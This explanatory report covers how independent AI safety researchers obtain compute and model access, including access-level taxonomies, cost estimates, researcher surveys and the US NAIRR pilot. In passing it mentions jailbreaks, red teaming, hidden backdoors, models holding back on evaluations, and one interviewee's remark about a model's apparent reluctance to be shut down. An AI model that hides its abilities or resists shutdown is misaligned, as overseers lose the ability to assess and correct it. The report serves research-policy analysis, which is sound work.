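# Subsidized Compute and Model Access for Independent AI Safety Research

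## What outside safety researchers need and how it is supplied

Independent AI safety research examines the risks and safeguards of AI systems and is done by people who do not work for the company whose system they study. University groups, nonprofit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and people on short fellowships all do this work. Some test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Others look for signs that a model deceives its users, try to make its safeguards fail (red teaming), or examine its internal workings to see how it arrives at its answers (interpretability). "Independent" refers only to the employer, so an independent researcher can still rely on the company for nearly everything the work requires.

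Outside researchers run short of compute and privileged access. Compute is processing capacity for training, running or studying models. It is usually counted in GPU-hours (one graphics processor for one hour), and anyone with enough money can rent it. API credits can also be bought. They are prepaid use of a company's models through its programming interface, or API, which lets a researcher's own software send prompts in bulk and receive answers, but doesn't give the researcher the model itself. Privileged access is what ordinary customers cannot buy, such as use of a model before its release, a company's internal test records, or an hour with the engineers who trained the system.

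A university lab that can afford a model may still not be allowed to use it. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together in 2026 at the same price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the successor Fable 5.1 was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in areas like cybersecurity and the life sciences.

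The online essay *Model access for third-parties* calls the difference between what a company's staff can use and what outsiders can use the "model access gap". Part of the essay's concern is about models as research tools. If AI models do more and more research work, outsiders with weaker models will get less safety work done, whatever system they are studying.

Toby Shevlane described the usual compromise in *Structured access* (2022). The developer keeps the model on its own machines, and outsiders use it through an interface that limits what they can do and prevents them from getting around those limits by altering or copying the model. An ordinary API works this way, but a developer could also let a researcher run a test on the model's inner workings and see only the result. Stephen Casper and colleagues, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), describe a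 broader version called "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders can run any process on the model but cannot copy it.

Developers mostly decide how much access outside researchers get. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) called the companies' procedures for these decisions ad hoc and opaque. They noted that OpenAI had a policy of restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but no criteria for who counted as trusted.

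### What each level of access permits

The lowest level of access is sampling, or black-box access, in which a researcher sends prompts and reads the answers. This is enough for a good deal of research. A tester can measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, compare it with its rivals, or look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sorted 66 safety papers from 2020 to early 2023 by the access each one used. Five of the 15 papers on evaluation used only an API, but none of the 25 on interpretability did, nor did any of the 19 on alignment (making models behave as their users and developers intend).

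Sampling is an inefficient way to measure rare behavior. If a model gives a harmful one-word answer one time in a thousand, a researcher who asks a thousand times has a 37 percent chance of never seeing it (0.999 to the power of 1,000). Getting the standard error down to a tenth of the true rate takes about 100,000 tries. At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities before picking a token. A researcher who can see those probabilities can read the one-in-a-thousand figure from a single query. For a longer answer, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of its tokens in sequence, though that gives the chance of one exact wording and excludes paraphrases. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that these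 probabilities can also reveal trade secrets, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

Researchers also need fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data. It can show that earlier tests underestimated a model's abilities, for example if a little extra training brings out a dangerous skill that no prompt had elicited. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample involved fine-tuning. Some projects also need a custom loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training, to reward or penalize a particular behavior.

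White-box access gives researchers a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a prompt. Researchers can then train a probe, a small classifier meant to detect from the activations whether, for example, the model is treating a statement as false. They can also set one component to zero and rerun the model to see which behavior disappears. Interpretability and some of the stronger attack methods depend on this kind of work.

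An assessor might also want several kinds of access that do not fit neatly on this ladder. The raw chain of thought is the unedited reasoning text a model writes before its answer, and companies often withhold it. It can help an assessor tell whether a model that fails a task is unable to do it, refusing, or holding back. A "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, serves a related purpose, because refusals can hide what the underlying model can do. Snapshots from different points in training show when an ability emerged. Training data helps settle whether a worrying behavior was copied from examples or arose without them.

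Even basic facts about a model can affect what research is possible. Bucknall and Trager cite a paper by Wei and colleagues, who dropped a comparison between two OpenAI model families because they could not find out whether the two started from the same base model. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for this last group of goods, which covers information about how a company developed and deployed a system. It includes internal documents and conversations with staff, who may be the only people able to say what the documents leave out.

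### The January 2026 taxonomy

Researchers do not use the terms "grey-box" and "white-box" consistently. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, define grey-box access as partial access to a model's internals. They count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box and only fine-tuning with a custom loss function as white-box. If a company reports giving evaluators "grey-box access", readers therefore cannot tell from that term alone whether the evaluators could fine-tune the model.

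For dangerous capability evaluations, Charnock and colleagues divide access into access to the model, information about the model, and time. Information covers the training data, the deployment settings, the company's own test results and its safeguards, and a company can disclose each minimally, substantially or comprehensively. For test results, minimal disclosure might be a bare assurance, as when OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones. Comprehensive disclosure would mean sharing the full internal reports, with the red-teaming transcripts.

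They then bundle the three matters into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Sampling before release; training snapshots; helpful-only version; raw chain of thought; safety filters on or off | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model); topics in the training data; assertions about internal tests; list and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
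| AL2 | Fine-tuning on any data; output probabilities; choice of sampling method; responses of safety filters | Detailed description of internal test methods; settings for tools and for running the model | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients (the signals that guide training); fine-tuning with a custom loss function; direct access to safety filters | Detailed breakdown of training data; full internal reports and transcripts; rules for employee access | More than 20 business days |

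Charnock and colleagues based the levels on their reading of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is also the source of the 20 days. Actual access has been much more limited. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, too little time to meet even the lowest level. In a week or two, an evaluator can run existing tests but can seldom design new ones or repeat those that broke. At the other end of the scale, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, one whose weights the company keeps to itself. They acknowledge that they had only public information, so private arrangements may have gone further. That month, Miles Brundage and colleagues similarly described access beyond the black box as "highly limited" in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

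A generous supply of one resource only partly makes up for a shortage of another. Access to output probabilities saves evaluators time because they need fewer samples. But a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behavior) is still hard to find by sampling, however many documents an evaluator has, and a large set of internal reports is of little use to someone with only five days to read it.

The levels have seen some adoption. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) used them in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the British defense think tank RUSI in a project that Google supported. However, they place the raw chain of thought at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues place it at AL1, a difference that matters to an evaluator negotiating with a company.

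### Three projects and what they cost

To test a public chatbot, a researcher needs a customer account, some programming skill and money for API calls. A researcher who writes 2,000 prompts and collects ten answers to each, with 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per answer, uses 10 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which brings the bill to $880. The same test costs $220 on GPT-6 Sol, for which OpenAI charges $2 and $10. API credits would cover the whole expense.

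An interpretability study of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, needs GPUs instead. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* put the median on-demand price in November 2026 at $1.94 an hour for Nvidia's older A100 chip, $3.92 for the H100 and $4.61 for the H200. A model with 8 billion parameters (individual weights) fits on a single A100, and 300 hours of work on it costs about $580. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. Holding it takes at least two H100s, though a server of eight is more comfortable. Using that server for 30 days takes 5,760 GPU-hours and costs about $22,600.

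For a model with a trillion parameters, two servers of eight H200s each would be a sensible minimum, and a month on those costs about $53,000. That estimate is rough because Sarı found H200 listings from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour, not all for the same configuration, which would put the monthly cost between $24,000 and $159,000. A graduate student can probably find $580, but at the larger sums, whether the study happens starts to depend on a subsidy.

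The third project is an assessment of an unreleased model. Suppose the evaluators run 1,000 tasks in which the model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own and writing 100,000 tokens per task. An unreleased model has no list price, but at Fable 5.2's rate the output would cost $4,000. Staff would cost far more. Three skilled evaluators working for 20 business days would cost $48,000 at $800 per person per day, which is an assumed rate and perhaps a low one. Funding alone doesn't give the evaluators the access they need. They also need the company's consent, a helpful-only version of the model, its raw chain of thought, someone inside the company to answer questions, and enough time before the launch.

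### What open weights solve

Researchers who have a model's weights can read its activations, see every output probability, fine-tune it with any loss function and read its unedited chain of thought, and with an open-weight model they need nobody's permission to do so. The model also stays the same from year to year, so others can repeat the work, whereas a company may withdraw a model from its API. Researchers still have to pay for GPUs. Academics have relied heavily on open models. Of the 18 papers by academic researchers in Bucknall and Trager's sample, ten used only open models and one used a model to which its authors had internal access. Of the 37 papers from industry labs, seven used only open models and 26 used models to which their authors had internal access.

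Open weights don't help researchers answer questions about a particular closed system, such as whether the safety filters around Claude or ChatGPT work, what an unreleased model can do, or whether a company's account of its own testing is accurate. Findings from open models may carry over to closed ones, but checking this requires access to the closed model. Open weights also don't include the training data, unless the developer publishes it separately. Some abilities appear only in the most capable models, so researchers studying those abilities need access to those models.

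### Who supplies it, and what to ask of them

Four kinds of supplier try to fill these gaps. Governments run public computing programs, and their AI safety institutes fund outside research. Charities give grants that researchers can spend on GPUs or API use, and sometimes provide the computing itself. AI companies give API credits and fellowships, and only they can grant privileged access to their own closed models. Competition organizers let many people test the same systems at once, with the company's agreement if the systems are closed. Much of this support is in-kind subsidy, meaning compute, credits or access instead of money, so the supplier also decides what the researcher can do with it.

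Such a program can be judged by what research it made possible, whom it selected, and how free the researchers were from the supplier. The evidence on each comes from different places. Researchers can say in a survey which projects they gave up for lack of access, but people misjudge what they would have done with more. A program's records list its recipients and perhaps their papers, but they seldom cover rejected applicants, so they don't show what would have happened without the subsidy (the counterfactual). Experimenters can isolate the effect of access by giving similar teams different levels of it and comparing what they find. But because the experimenters pick the teams, such a trial doesn't show how a company decides whom to trust. Freedom from the supplier depends partly on contracts, for instance on whether a company holds a redaction right, the power to remove information from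 a report before publication. Even a full set of contracts would not show which questions an evaluator avoided for fear of losing access the next year.

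## What surveys and interviews say researchers cannot do

The most cited figures on academic computing come from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024), which surveyed academics in April 2024 about the hardware they could use for a single project. The survey circulated for three weeks by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions answered, about 60 percent of them PhD students.

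A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents had four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days, and 10 percent had some access to H100s, then Nvidia's newest data-center chip. Some respondents waited two or three days for a GPU to come free. In 41 percent of cases the university's cluster couldn't spread one job over several machines, and 85 percent of respondents had no budget for renting cloud computers. The 85 percent figure may be too high, because the question was about "your monthly budget" and PhD students seldom hold a budget.

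Sixty-six percent of respondents rated their access to GPUs at 3 or lower out of 5. On the questionnaire, a 3 meant "I can run many but not all experiments that I wish to", so the 66 percent includes both people who can barely work and people who would like somewhat more access.

Between 70 and 80 percent of respondents used their GPUs for fine-tuning, running models or training small ones, and 57 percent for analyzing models. Only 17 percent did any pre-training (training a model from scratch), all of it on models with under a billion parameters. Most safety research resembles the more common uses. Four A100s for five days provide 480 GPU-hours, more than the 300 in the earlier example of a small interpretability study. Most respondents could not get the eight H100s for a month in the larger example.

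### The arithmetic of academic hardware

Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long such hardware would take to pre-train a model. Their main example was Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters that its developers had trained on 64 GPUs in three days. For each machine, they found the largest batch of data that fitted in memory, timed a few training steps, and extrapolated to the 143,000 steps of the original run. Four A100s would need 41 days on default settings, or 18 days with the fastest of up to 22 combinations of memory-saving methods they tried.

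The last column below spreads each machine's price over a five-year life and leaves out electricity.

| Machine | Price, September 2024 | Days to train Pythia-1B | Hardware cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two RTX 3090s (gaming cards) | $4,000 | 108 | about $240 |
| Four A100s | $85,000 | 18 | about $840 |
| Four H100s | $130,000 | 8 | about $570 |
| Eight H100s | $250,000 | 4 | about $550 |

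The paper's title comes from the first and third rows. A poor lab can do the same run as a rich one for less money if it can wait three and a half months for the result. The wait becomes impractical for larger models such as Pythia-6.9B, which would take 170 days on four A100s.

The 108-day estimate looks too short. Khandelwal and colleagues put the training of Pythia-1B at 1.9 × 10²¹ operations and the speed of a 3090 at 70 trillion operations per second. At that speed, two cards running nonstop would need 157 days. Either the quoted speed is too low, or timing only a few steps overestimated how fast the cards run. A complete run would have settled the question, but the whole study used only about 2,000 GPU-hours, and one full run takes over 1,700 even on A100s.

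A lab that wants one run and can spend money on rentals also no longer has to make the choice in the title, between $100,000 and 100 days. At Sarı's median price for November 2026, renting four H100s for eight days cost about $3,000, less than the two gaming cards cost to buy in 2024. For steady use, owning was much cheaper in 2024, when a machine with eight A100s cost under $200,000 to buy and roughly $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

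### The gap between universities and companies

Other researchers measured the shortage by studying papers and models instead of asking people. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) analyzed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that large technology firms and the top 50 universities had become more prominent since deep learning took off in 2012, and attributed the growing gap between large firms and other universities to a "compute divide".

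*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and found that, among those in the top quarter for computing power at the time, the share from academic labs fell from around 65 percent in the early 2010s to about 10 percent in the early 2020s. It also compared the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. Teams with industry authors used machines that were on average five times as powerful as those of academic teams, and about 30 percent of industry teams had better equipment than the best academic ones.

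Besiroglu and colleagues feared that academics would lose the ability to scrutinize influential models, and they wanted public computing programs to favor interpretability, safety and security. Their data only partly support the fear. Academics had stopped building the largest models, but scrutiny doesn't always require building a model, because outsiders can study one they can download. BERT, a language model that Google released openly in 2018, was the subject of 65 papers at NeurIPS in 2021, around 3 percent of the total. Besides lack of money, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed the gap with industry to universities' lack of engineers who can run large clusters and to academics' wider range of research questions, many of which need little compute.

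*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that by 2024 industry was producing nearly 90 percent of notable models, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. The gap in research spending between universities has also widened. In a survey of 57 American computing departments, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while the 10th and 25th percentiles barely moved, so a figure for the "typical academic" now describes fewer people than before. Yet in November 2026 Allen and Taufer still relied on the April 2024 survey for GPUs per researcher, and they called for new surveys and interviews.

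### A larger survey of finished papers

The closest substitute is a study by Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. They examined papers on foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many uses) from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. They also surveyed 229 first authors from 118 institutions about 312 papers. They recruited respondents through university email lists and social media and gave each a $20 gift card.

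Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, the same number that Khandelwal's respondents could typically get. A few very large projects raised the mean to 46. The true median is probably above four. Only about one paper in six gave a GPU count, and for the 140 papers where Hao and colleagues could compare the published count with the author's own count, 46 percent of authors had used more GPUs than they reported. Some said the extra GPUs were for experiments not included in the paper.

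Hao and colleagues found no significant overall difference in GPU numbers between academic and industry papers, though industry dominated at the top of the range. A few very large machines can raise an average, which could explain why this finding seems to contradict the fivefold gap of 2021. Most company researchers use hardware much like a professor's for their papers, but a few company teams have huge clusters with no equivalent at universities.

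The survey can't show how much research the shortage prevented, because authors were eligible only if they had finished their paper and posted it publicly. A student who gave up in the second month for lack of GPUs had no paper to report on, so the figure of four GPUs reflects only what was enough for completed work.

Whether more compute would have produced better work is a separate question. Hao and colleagues found that papers that used more computing power drew more citations, though the link with the number of GPUs was modest. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by studying leading conference papers on language processing. Both results are limited evidence about safety research, because citations are a poor measure of whether someone found a dangerous flaw. The 2026 study also counted only GPUs that authors reported,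 so it didn't capture work done through a company's API. Khandelwal and colleagues didn't ask about API spending either, and neither survey singled out safety researchers.

### What twelve researchers wanted from model developers

There is less data on access, but it is more detailed. Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 AI researchers in 2023, chosen to cover different fields, employers and levels of seniority. Most interviews lasted half an hour. Six of the researchers worked on alignment, four on evaluations and two on interpretability. Eight were academics, two of them on sabbatical at companies, and the other four worked for AI companies.

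Seven of the eight academics said that model access affected which projects they took on. One wanted to compare fine-tuning on worked examples with reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's judgments of a model's answers), but could not because OpenAI's API offered only the first. Another had a project on how fine-tuning changes a model's behavior, and an API without fine-tuning was useless for it. Fine-tuning the largest open models instead was too expensive and complicated.

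A third researcher studied how models keep track of variables, as when a user says that X stands for sunflowers and then talks about X. Large commercial models did this easily, but an open model with 20 billion parameters struggled, so there was little point in studying its inner workings. This example is dated, since open models now have up to a trillion parameters.

Eight interviewees complained that they knew too little about the models they were testing. One described a company replacing a model halfway through an analysis without telling anyone. Another said that a model's apparent reluctance to be shut down is hard to interpret without access to its training data.

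Researchers complained less about work that needs only prompts and answers. Evaluation researchers said they could still run plenty of useful tests this way, though a PhD student added that statistically solid results got expensive without free credits. Interpretability researchers said their methods were still too immature for the largest models, so in 2023, at least, getting the weights of GPT-4 would not have helped many of them.

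The researchers who report these needs would benefit if companies believed them, but some of their claims are still hard to dismiss. A compute shortage usually means a longer wait or a smaller experiment, and its importance is easy to overstate. Lack of model access makes some projects impossible by definition, such as a study of fine-tuning when researchers cannot fine-tune the model. One interviewee also described something close to a before-and-after test. The interviewee's group had tried using a model's feedback to improve other models, got mediocre results with an older OpenAI model, and began reconsidering the project when the model behind ChatGPT became available through the API.

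### What developers offered in 2024

Bucknall and Trager used the interviews to specify a "research API" that would reserve its more sensitive functions for trusted researchers. A year later, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, checked what access OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney provided. They worked at the consultancy AWO, with support from the Mozilla Foundation, and relied on company documents and interviews with researchers. They don't say how many researchers they interviewed or how they found them, so the report is better evidence of what the companies offered than of how many researchers were dissatisfied with it.

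| Request in the 2023 interviews | Position in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Possible through many of the APIs, but not under Anthropic's program of free credits |
| Output probabilities | OpenAI showed them for the five likeliest tokens |
| Versions that stay the same | Google published fixed versions with end dates, and Cohere documented its versions; most developers fell short |
| Related models of different sizes, and base models without safety training | Often unavailable |
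| Training data | Unavailable from the leading developers |
| Affordable testing | OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere took applications for subsidized use |

Harrington and Vermeulen also credit Inflection with a subsidy program in their text, but they say in their annex that it had none. Midjourney, which makes images, banned all automated use, which rules out most systematic testing.

They added two complaints that had been less prominent in 2023. The first was that developers shared nothing about how people were using their models, so outsiders had to guess which risks were common in practice. The second was that a researcher trying to make a model misbehave looks to a company much like a criminal doing the same thing. Four of the six developers had suspended accounts used for public-interest research, and legal protection for such work was patchy.

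### Which complaints still held in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI announced free access to its most advanced models for 100,000 academics, at roughly the level of its $200-a-month subscription. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* reported that the program is for mathematics and the sciences broadly, not specifically for people who study AI. The offer saves a biologist the cost of a subscription, but it doesn't include the model weights and training data that AI researchers mainly ask for. Safety researchers can use the models as capable assistants but can't examine their internals without the weights.

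OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that keeping weights closed helps prevent misuse. Researchers have replied that limited access hinders independent evaluation, safety work and replication. The companies' argument is serious for weights, since nobody can recall them after a leak, but it applies less well to training data. Harrington and Vermeulen attribute developers' secrecy about data to legal risk, reputation and competition. A company could reduce those risks by letting vetted researchers search the data without taking a copy.

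Complaints about the terms of access also persisted. In May, RUSI held an event for about 40 experts from AI companies, evaluation groups, cybersecurity and policy institutions. The event summary, *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, describes current approaches as fragmented and largely dependent on private companies, with no shared working definition of access. *Model access for third-parties* raises a newer concern, a "model access gap", which was not among the seven themes of the 2023 interviews. This is an argument about where access is heading, and no survey has yet measured the gap.

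### People the studies did not reach

The participants in all of these studies either chose to answer or were picked by the interviewers. People annoyed about their university's cluster are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it, which would exaggerate the shortage. Even a random sample of 50 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points around Khandelwal's 66 percent.

Missing the people who left the field has the opposite effect, making the shortage look less harmful. Someone who wanted to study deception in the largest models in 2022, could not get access and moved to another subject would not be in a sample drawn from finished papers, and would have had little reason to answer a survey about GPUs. Bucknall and Trager came closest to finding such cases by asking about dropped projects, but they asked people who were still in the field. To find the rest, researchers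 would have to start from a list made before the shortage had its effect, such as everyone who began a PhD in machine learning in a given year, and ask each person what they had meant to work on.

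## National research computing and the share that goes to safety

Public computing programs keep lists of who received time, on which machine and for what purpose, whereas surveys cover what researchers lacked. In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) keeps this list and gives researchers free computing, data and model access. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds much of academic computer science, runs NAIRR with other agencies and private partners.

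The idea for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) came from universities. Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Projects Greenlighted in National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024) says the heads of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI began organizing universities and technology companies in 2020. Congress ordered a task force that year, and in January 2023 the task force suggested starting with a pilot. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave NSF 90 days to launch one, according to Bates's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. The pilot opened in January 2024.

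Safety came first on paper. The first call for proposals from the NAIRR Pilot emphasized "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and listed five kinds of research aim:

- testing and validating AI systems
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias
- making models more interpretable and private
- protecting them against adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail)
- assuring that they respect societal values and safety guarantees

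Work on health, the environment or education could get time too, but as a second priority.

On May 6, 2024, the agencies named the first 35 projects. Twenty-seven got time on NSF-funded machines and eight on Department of Energy machines, including the Summit supercomputer in Tennessee. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) mentions language model safety, deepfake detection and privacy, as well as permafrost, lakes and agricultural pests.

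The program then grew quickly. Bates counted more than 150 awards in late 2024, and CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center* reported more than 400 research teams in 2025. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* put the total above 600 teams, plus 6,000 students. By September 2026 the figure was "over 800" projects according to NSF, or about 900 teams and educators according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). These sources count slightly different things, so the growth rate is rough.

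The program had no secure future for most of this time. Congress had neither fully authorized nor funded it as of June 2025, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025), and Government Executive (2026) reported that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026. On September 2, 2025, NSF invited bids for a permanent operations center in *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), with full proposals due the following February. In September 2026 it announced the winner, the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run the operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center on $35 million over five years.

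The $7 million a year pays for a web portal, user support, training and coordination. At November 2026 rental prices, it would rent only about 200 H100s year-round, so the machines still have to come from other budgets and from donors.

### From application to machine time

An applicant writes up to three pages on the scientific goal, the computing needed, the support needed and the team. According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), at least two reviewers then read each proposal, in roughly monthly rounds. A committee with a representative from every resource provider matches the successful projects to machines, and it may cut the hours or change the machine. Setting up the accounts takes one to three more weeks.

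The NAIRR Pilot's promised wait for a decision has grown. The call that opened in May 2024 promised decisions by the end of the month on requests submitted by the 15th, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *NAIRR Program*. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* gave the end of the following month, and by January 2026 Dahan and colleagues told applicants to expect an answer within three months. A researcher could therefore wait almost four months for a first GPU-hour, which is awkward for anyone studying a model that its developer may replace in the meantime. A newer start-up option offers up to three months on one resource, with a decision within two weeks.

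Projects in the first round had six months to finish, and later ones have had twelve. The first call asked for a two-paragraph update after one month, another after three months, and a three-page final report. All results had to be open and publishable. The program sets no upper limit on requests, but it pays only for computing. Teams need other money for salaries, so the program suits a professor with a grant much better than a small nonprofit without one.

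Companies sit on the matching committee because they provide many of the resources. Applicants who want only government machines can ask that nongovernment partners not see their applications. Applicants who want free credits to test OpenAI's models can't use this option because OpenAI provides the credits.

### What companies donated

The private contributions range from cloud computing to software. Microsoft offered $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud, according to Microsoft Research's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (2025). NSF announced that Voltage Park, a GPU rental company, had promised one million H100 hours. Those hours would cost about $3.9 million at the November 2026 median price. OpenAI and Anthropic provide access to their models.

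Donations can also stop. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause", leaving those from Microsoft, Voltage Park and a group led by IBM.

Donors also have their own priorities for the computing. In August 2025 Microsoft invited proposals for up to three "grand challenge" projects, each with up to $3.5 million in credits, according to UCF's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025). Of the seven finalists, two planned to work on Alzheimer's disease, two on chip design, and one each on cement, carbon capture and a drug model for motor neuron disease. None of the projects was mainly a study of AI risk, though one chip-design project aimed to build a sandbox so that AI agents could adjust the design software without making unsafe edits.

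### CSET's estimate of the computing power

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated how much computing the pilot had supplied. Its analysts looked up the speed of every chip in the six federally supported resources available in April 2024 and converted the speeds to half precision, a 16-bit number format common in AI. Together, the machines could perform 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations per second (3.77 exaFLOPS), which CSET equates to about 5,000 H100s. That conversion appears to use the slower version of the H100, and using the faster version gives a figure closer to 3,800.

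Capacity says little about what researchers received, because most of these machines were already busy with other science. CSET therefore read the hours off NAIRR's project list and, for each machine, calculated:

operations allocated = machine speed × hours allocated × 3,600 ÷ number of GPUs or nodes in the machine

Vivek Srikumar's group at the University of Utah, whose project was one of the first 35, received 20,000 hours on Delta, a machine in Illinois. Delta has roughly 800 GPUs and about 4 percent of the pilot's total speed, so the allocation comes to around 1.4 × 10²² operations. In theory, that is enough to train Pythia-1B, the model in Khandelwal's cost comparison, seven times.

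CSET calculated that the pilot had allocated 3.2 yottaFLOPs (3.2 × 10²⁴ operations) across all its projects, based on about 3.3 million GPU or node hours. The full set of machines could perform that many operations in under ten days. CSET estimated that training GPT-4 would take the same machines 64 days, so the pilot's total allocation was about 15 percent of the compute needed to train GPT-4.

CSET's estimate is too high in one respect, because it assumed that the hardware always ran at full speed, which it never does. It is too low in another, because it left out 750,000 hours that NAIRR had not assigned to a particular machine and everything that joined the pilot after April 2024.

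The bigger problem with the headline number is that Summit made up 87.5 percent of the capacity. Summit was for projects that needed at least a fifth of the machine, or about 5,500 GPUs, while the median paper in the survey by Hao and colleagues used four GPUs. Very few safety studies could have used Summit, and its owners planned to retire it in October 2024. Without it, the pilot's capacity was around 600 H100s.

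Newer machines have since made up some of the difference. The January 2026 list includes 1,360 H100-generation chips at five sites, though NAIRR users share them with other scientists.

### Counting the safety projects

How much of this went to safety depends heavily on how safety is defined. A strict definition would count only projects whose main question is about a risk, failure or safeguard of AI systems themselves. A looser one would count any project that fits one of the five aims in the first call.

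NAIRR publishes the title and abstract of every award. The table applies both rules to a small part of that record, the twelve research projects that agencies, laboratories and universities described individually in their announcements. It excludes courses and Microsoft's finalists. Nine of the twelve projects come from the first round.

| Project | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of compressed language models (Utah) | Yes | Yes |
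| Better AI vision models (New York University) | No | Yes |
| Teaching robots goals from human feedback (Stanford) | No | Yes |
| Monitoring intensive-care patients, with correction for bias (Stanford) | No | Yes |
| Trustworthy AI for science (Argonne machines) | No | Yes |
| Fast substitutes for large simulations (Argonne machines) | No | No |
| Tools for climate research (Argonne machines) | No | No |
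| Foundation model for lakes and rivers (Virginia Tech) | No | No |
| Mapping permafrost damage (Connecticut) | No | No |
| Materials for energy storage (Michigan) | No | No |
| Science videos for deaf students (Illinois) | No | No |
| Protein interactions (Washington) | No | No |

One of the twelve projects (8 percent) counts as safety research under the strict rule, and five (42 percent) count under the looser one. Some of these classifications are debatable. The Stanford robotics team wants robots to act on human priorities and behave safely around people, which many alignment researchers would consider part of their field. Counting that project and the New York one under the strict rule would raise the strict share to 25 percent.

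Twelve projects is a tiny sample, and press offices chose it. Even if it were random, the strict share could be from under 1 percent to almost 40 percent. The first-round announcement allows a partial check because it also mentions deepfake detection, federated models (trained without pooling everyone's data), privacy-preserving synthetic data and secure medical imaging. If each of those is one additional project, at least nine of the 35 pass the looser test, or about a quarter.

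The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* sampled NSF's AI grants from 2018 to 2022 and estimated that 10 to 15 percent of the funding supported trustworthy AI. Robustness received about 6 percent and interpretability about 2, with most of the rest going to privacy and fairness. Robustness and interpretability are closest to the strict rule, and their combined 8 percent matches the figure for the twelve projects. The match is partly luck, but it makes around a tenth a reasonable guess for the strict share.

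The share that goes to safety has probably fallen since the first round, when safety had priority. By January 2026, research applicants could choose among six focus areas. One combined "interpretability, security and trust" with AI methods for scientific discovery, and the others included automation, simulation and workforce training. Still, if a tenth of 900 teams worked on safety, that would be 90 teams, which is a lot for a field this size.

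The number of projects also doesn't show how much computing time each one received. The Utah group's 20,000 hours were 0.6 percent of CSET's total of 3.3 million. NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, reported 50,000 hours on Delta for its vision project. Dividing CSET's total by the 35 first-round projects gives an average of about 94,000 hours, so the one clear safety project in the table got much less than the average.

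The grant was still valuable. Its 20,000 GPU-hours would keep a typical academic's four GPUs busy for almost seven months and cost about $39,000 at the rental price of an A100.

### What the Utah and Stanford teams did with the time

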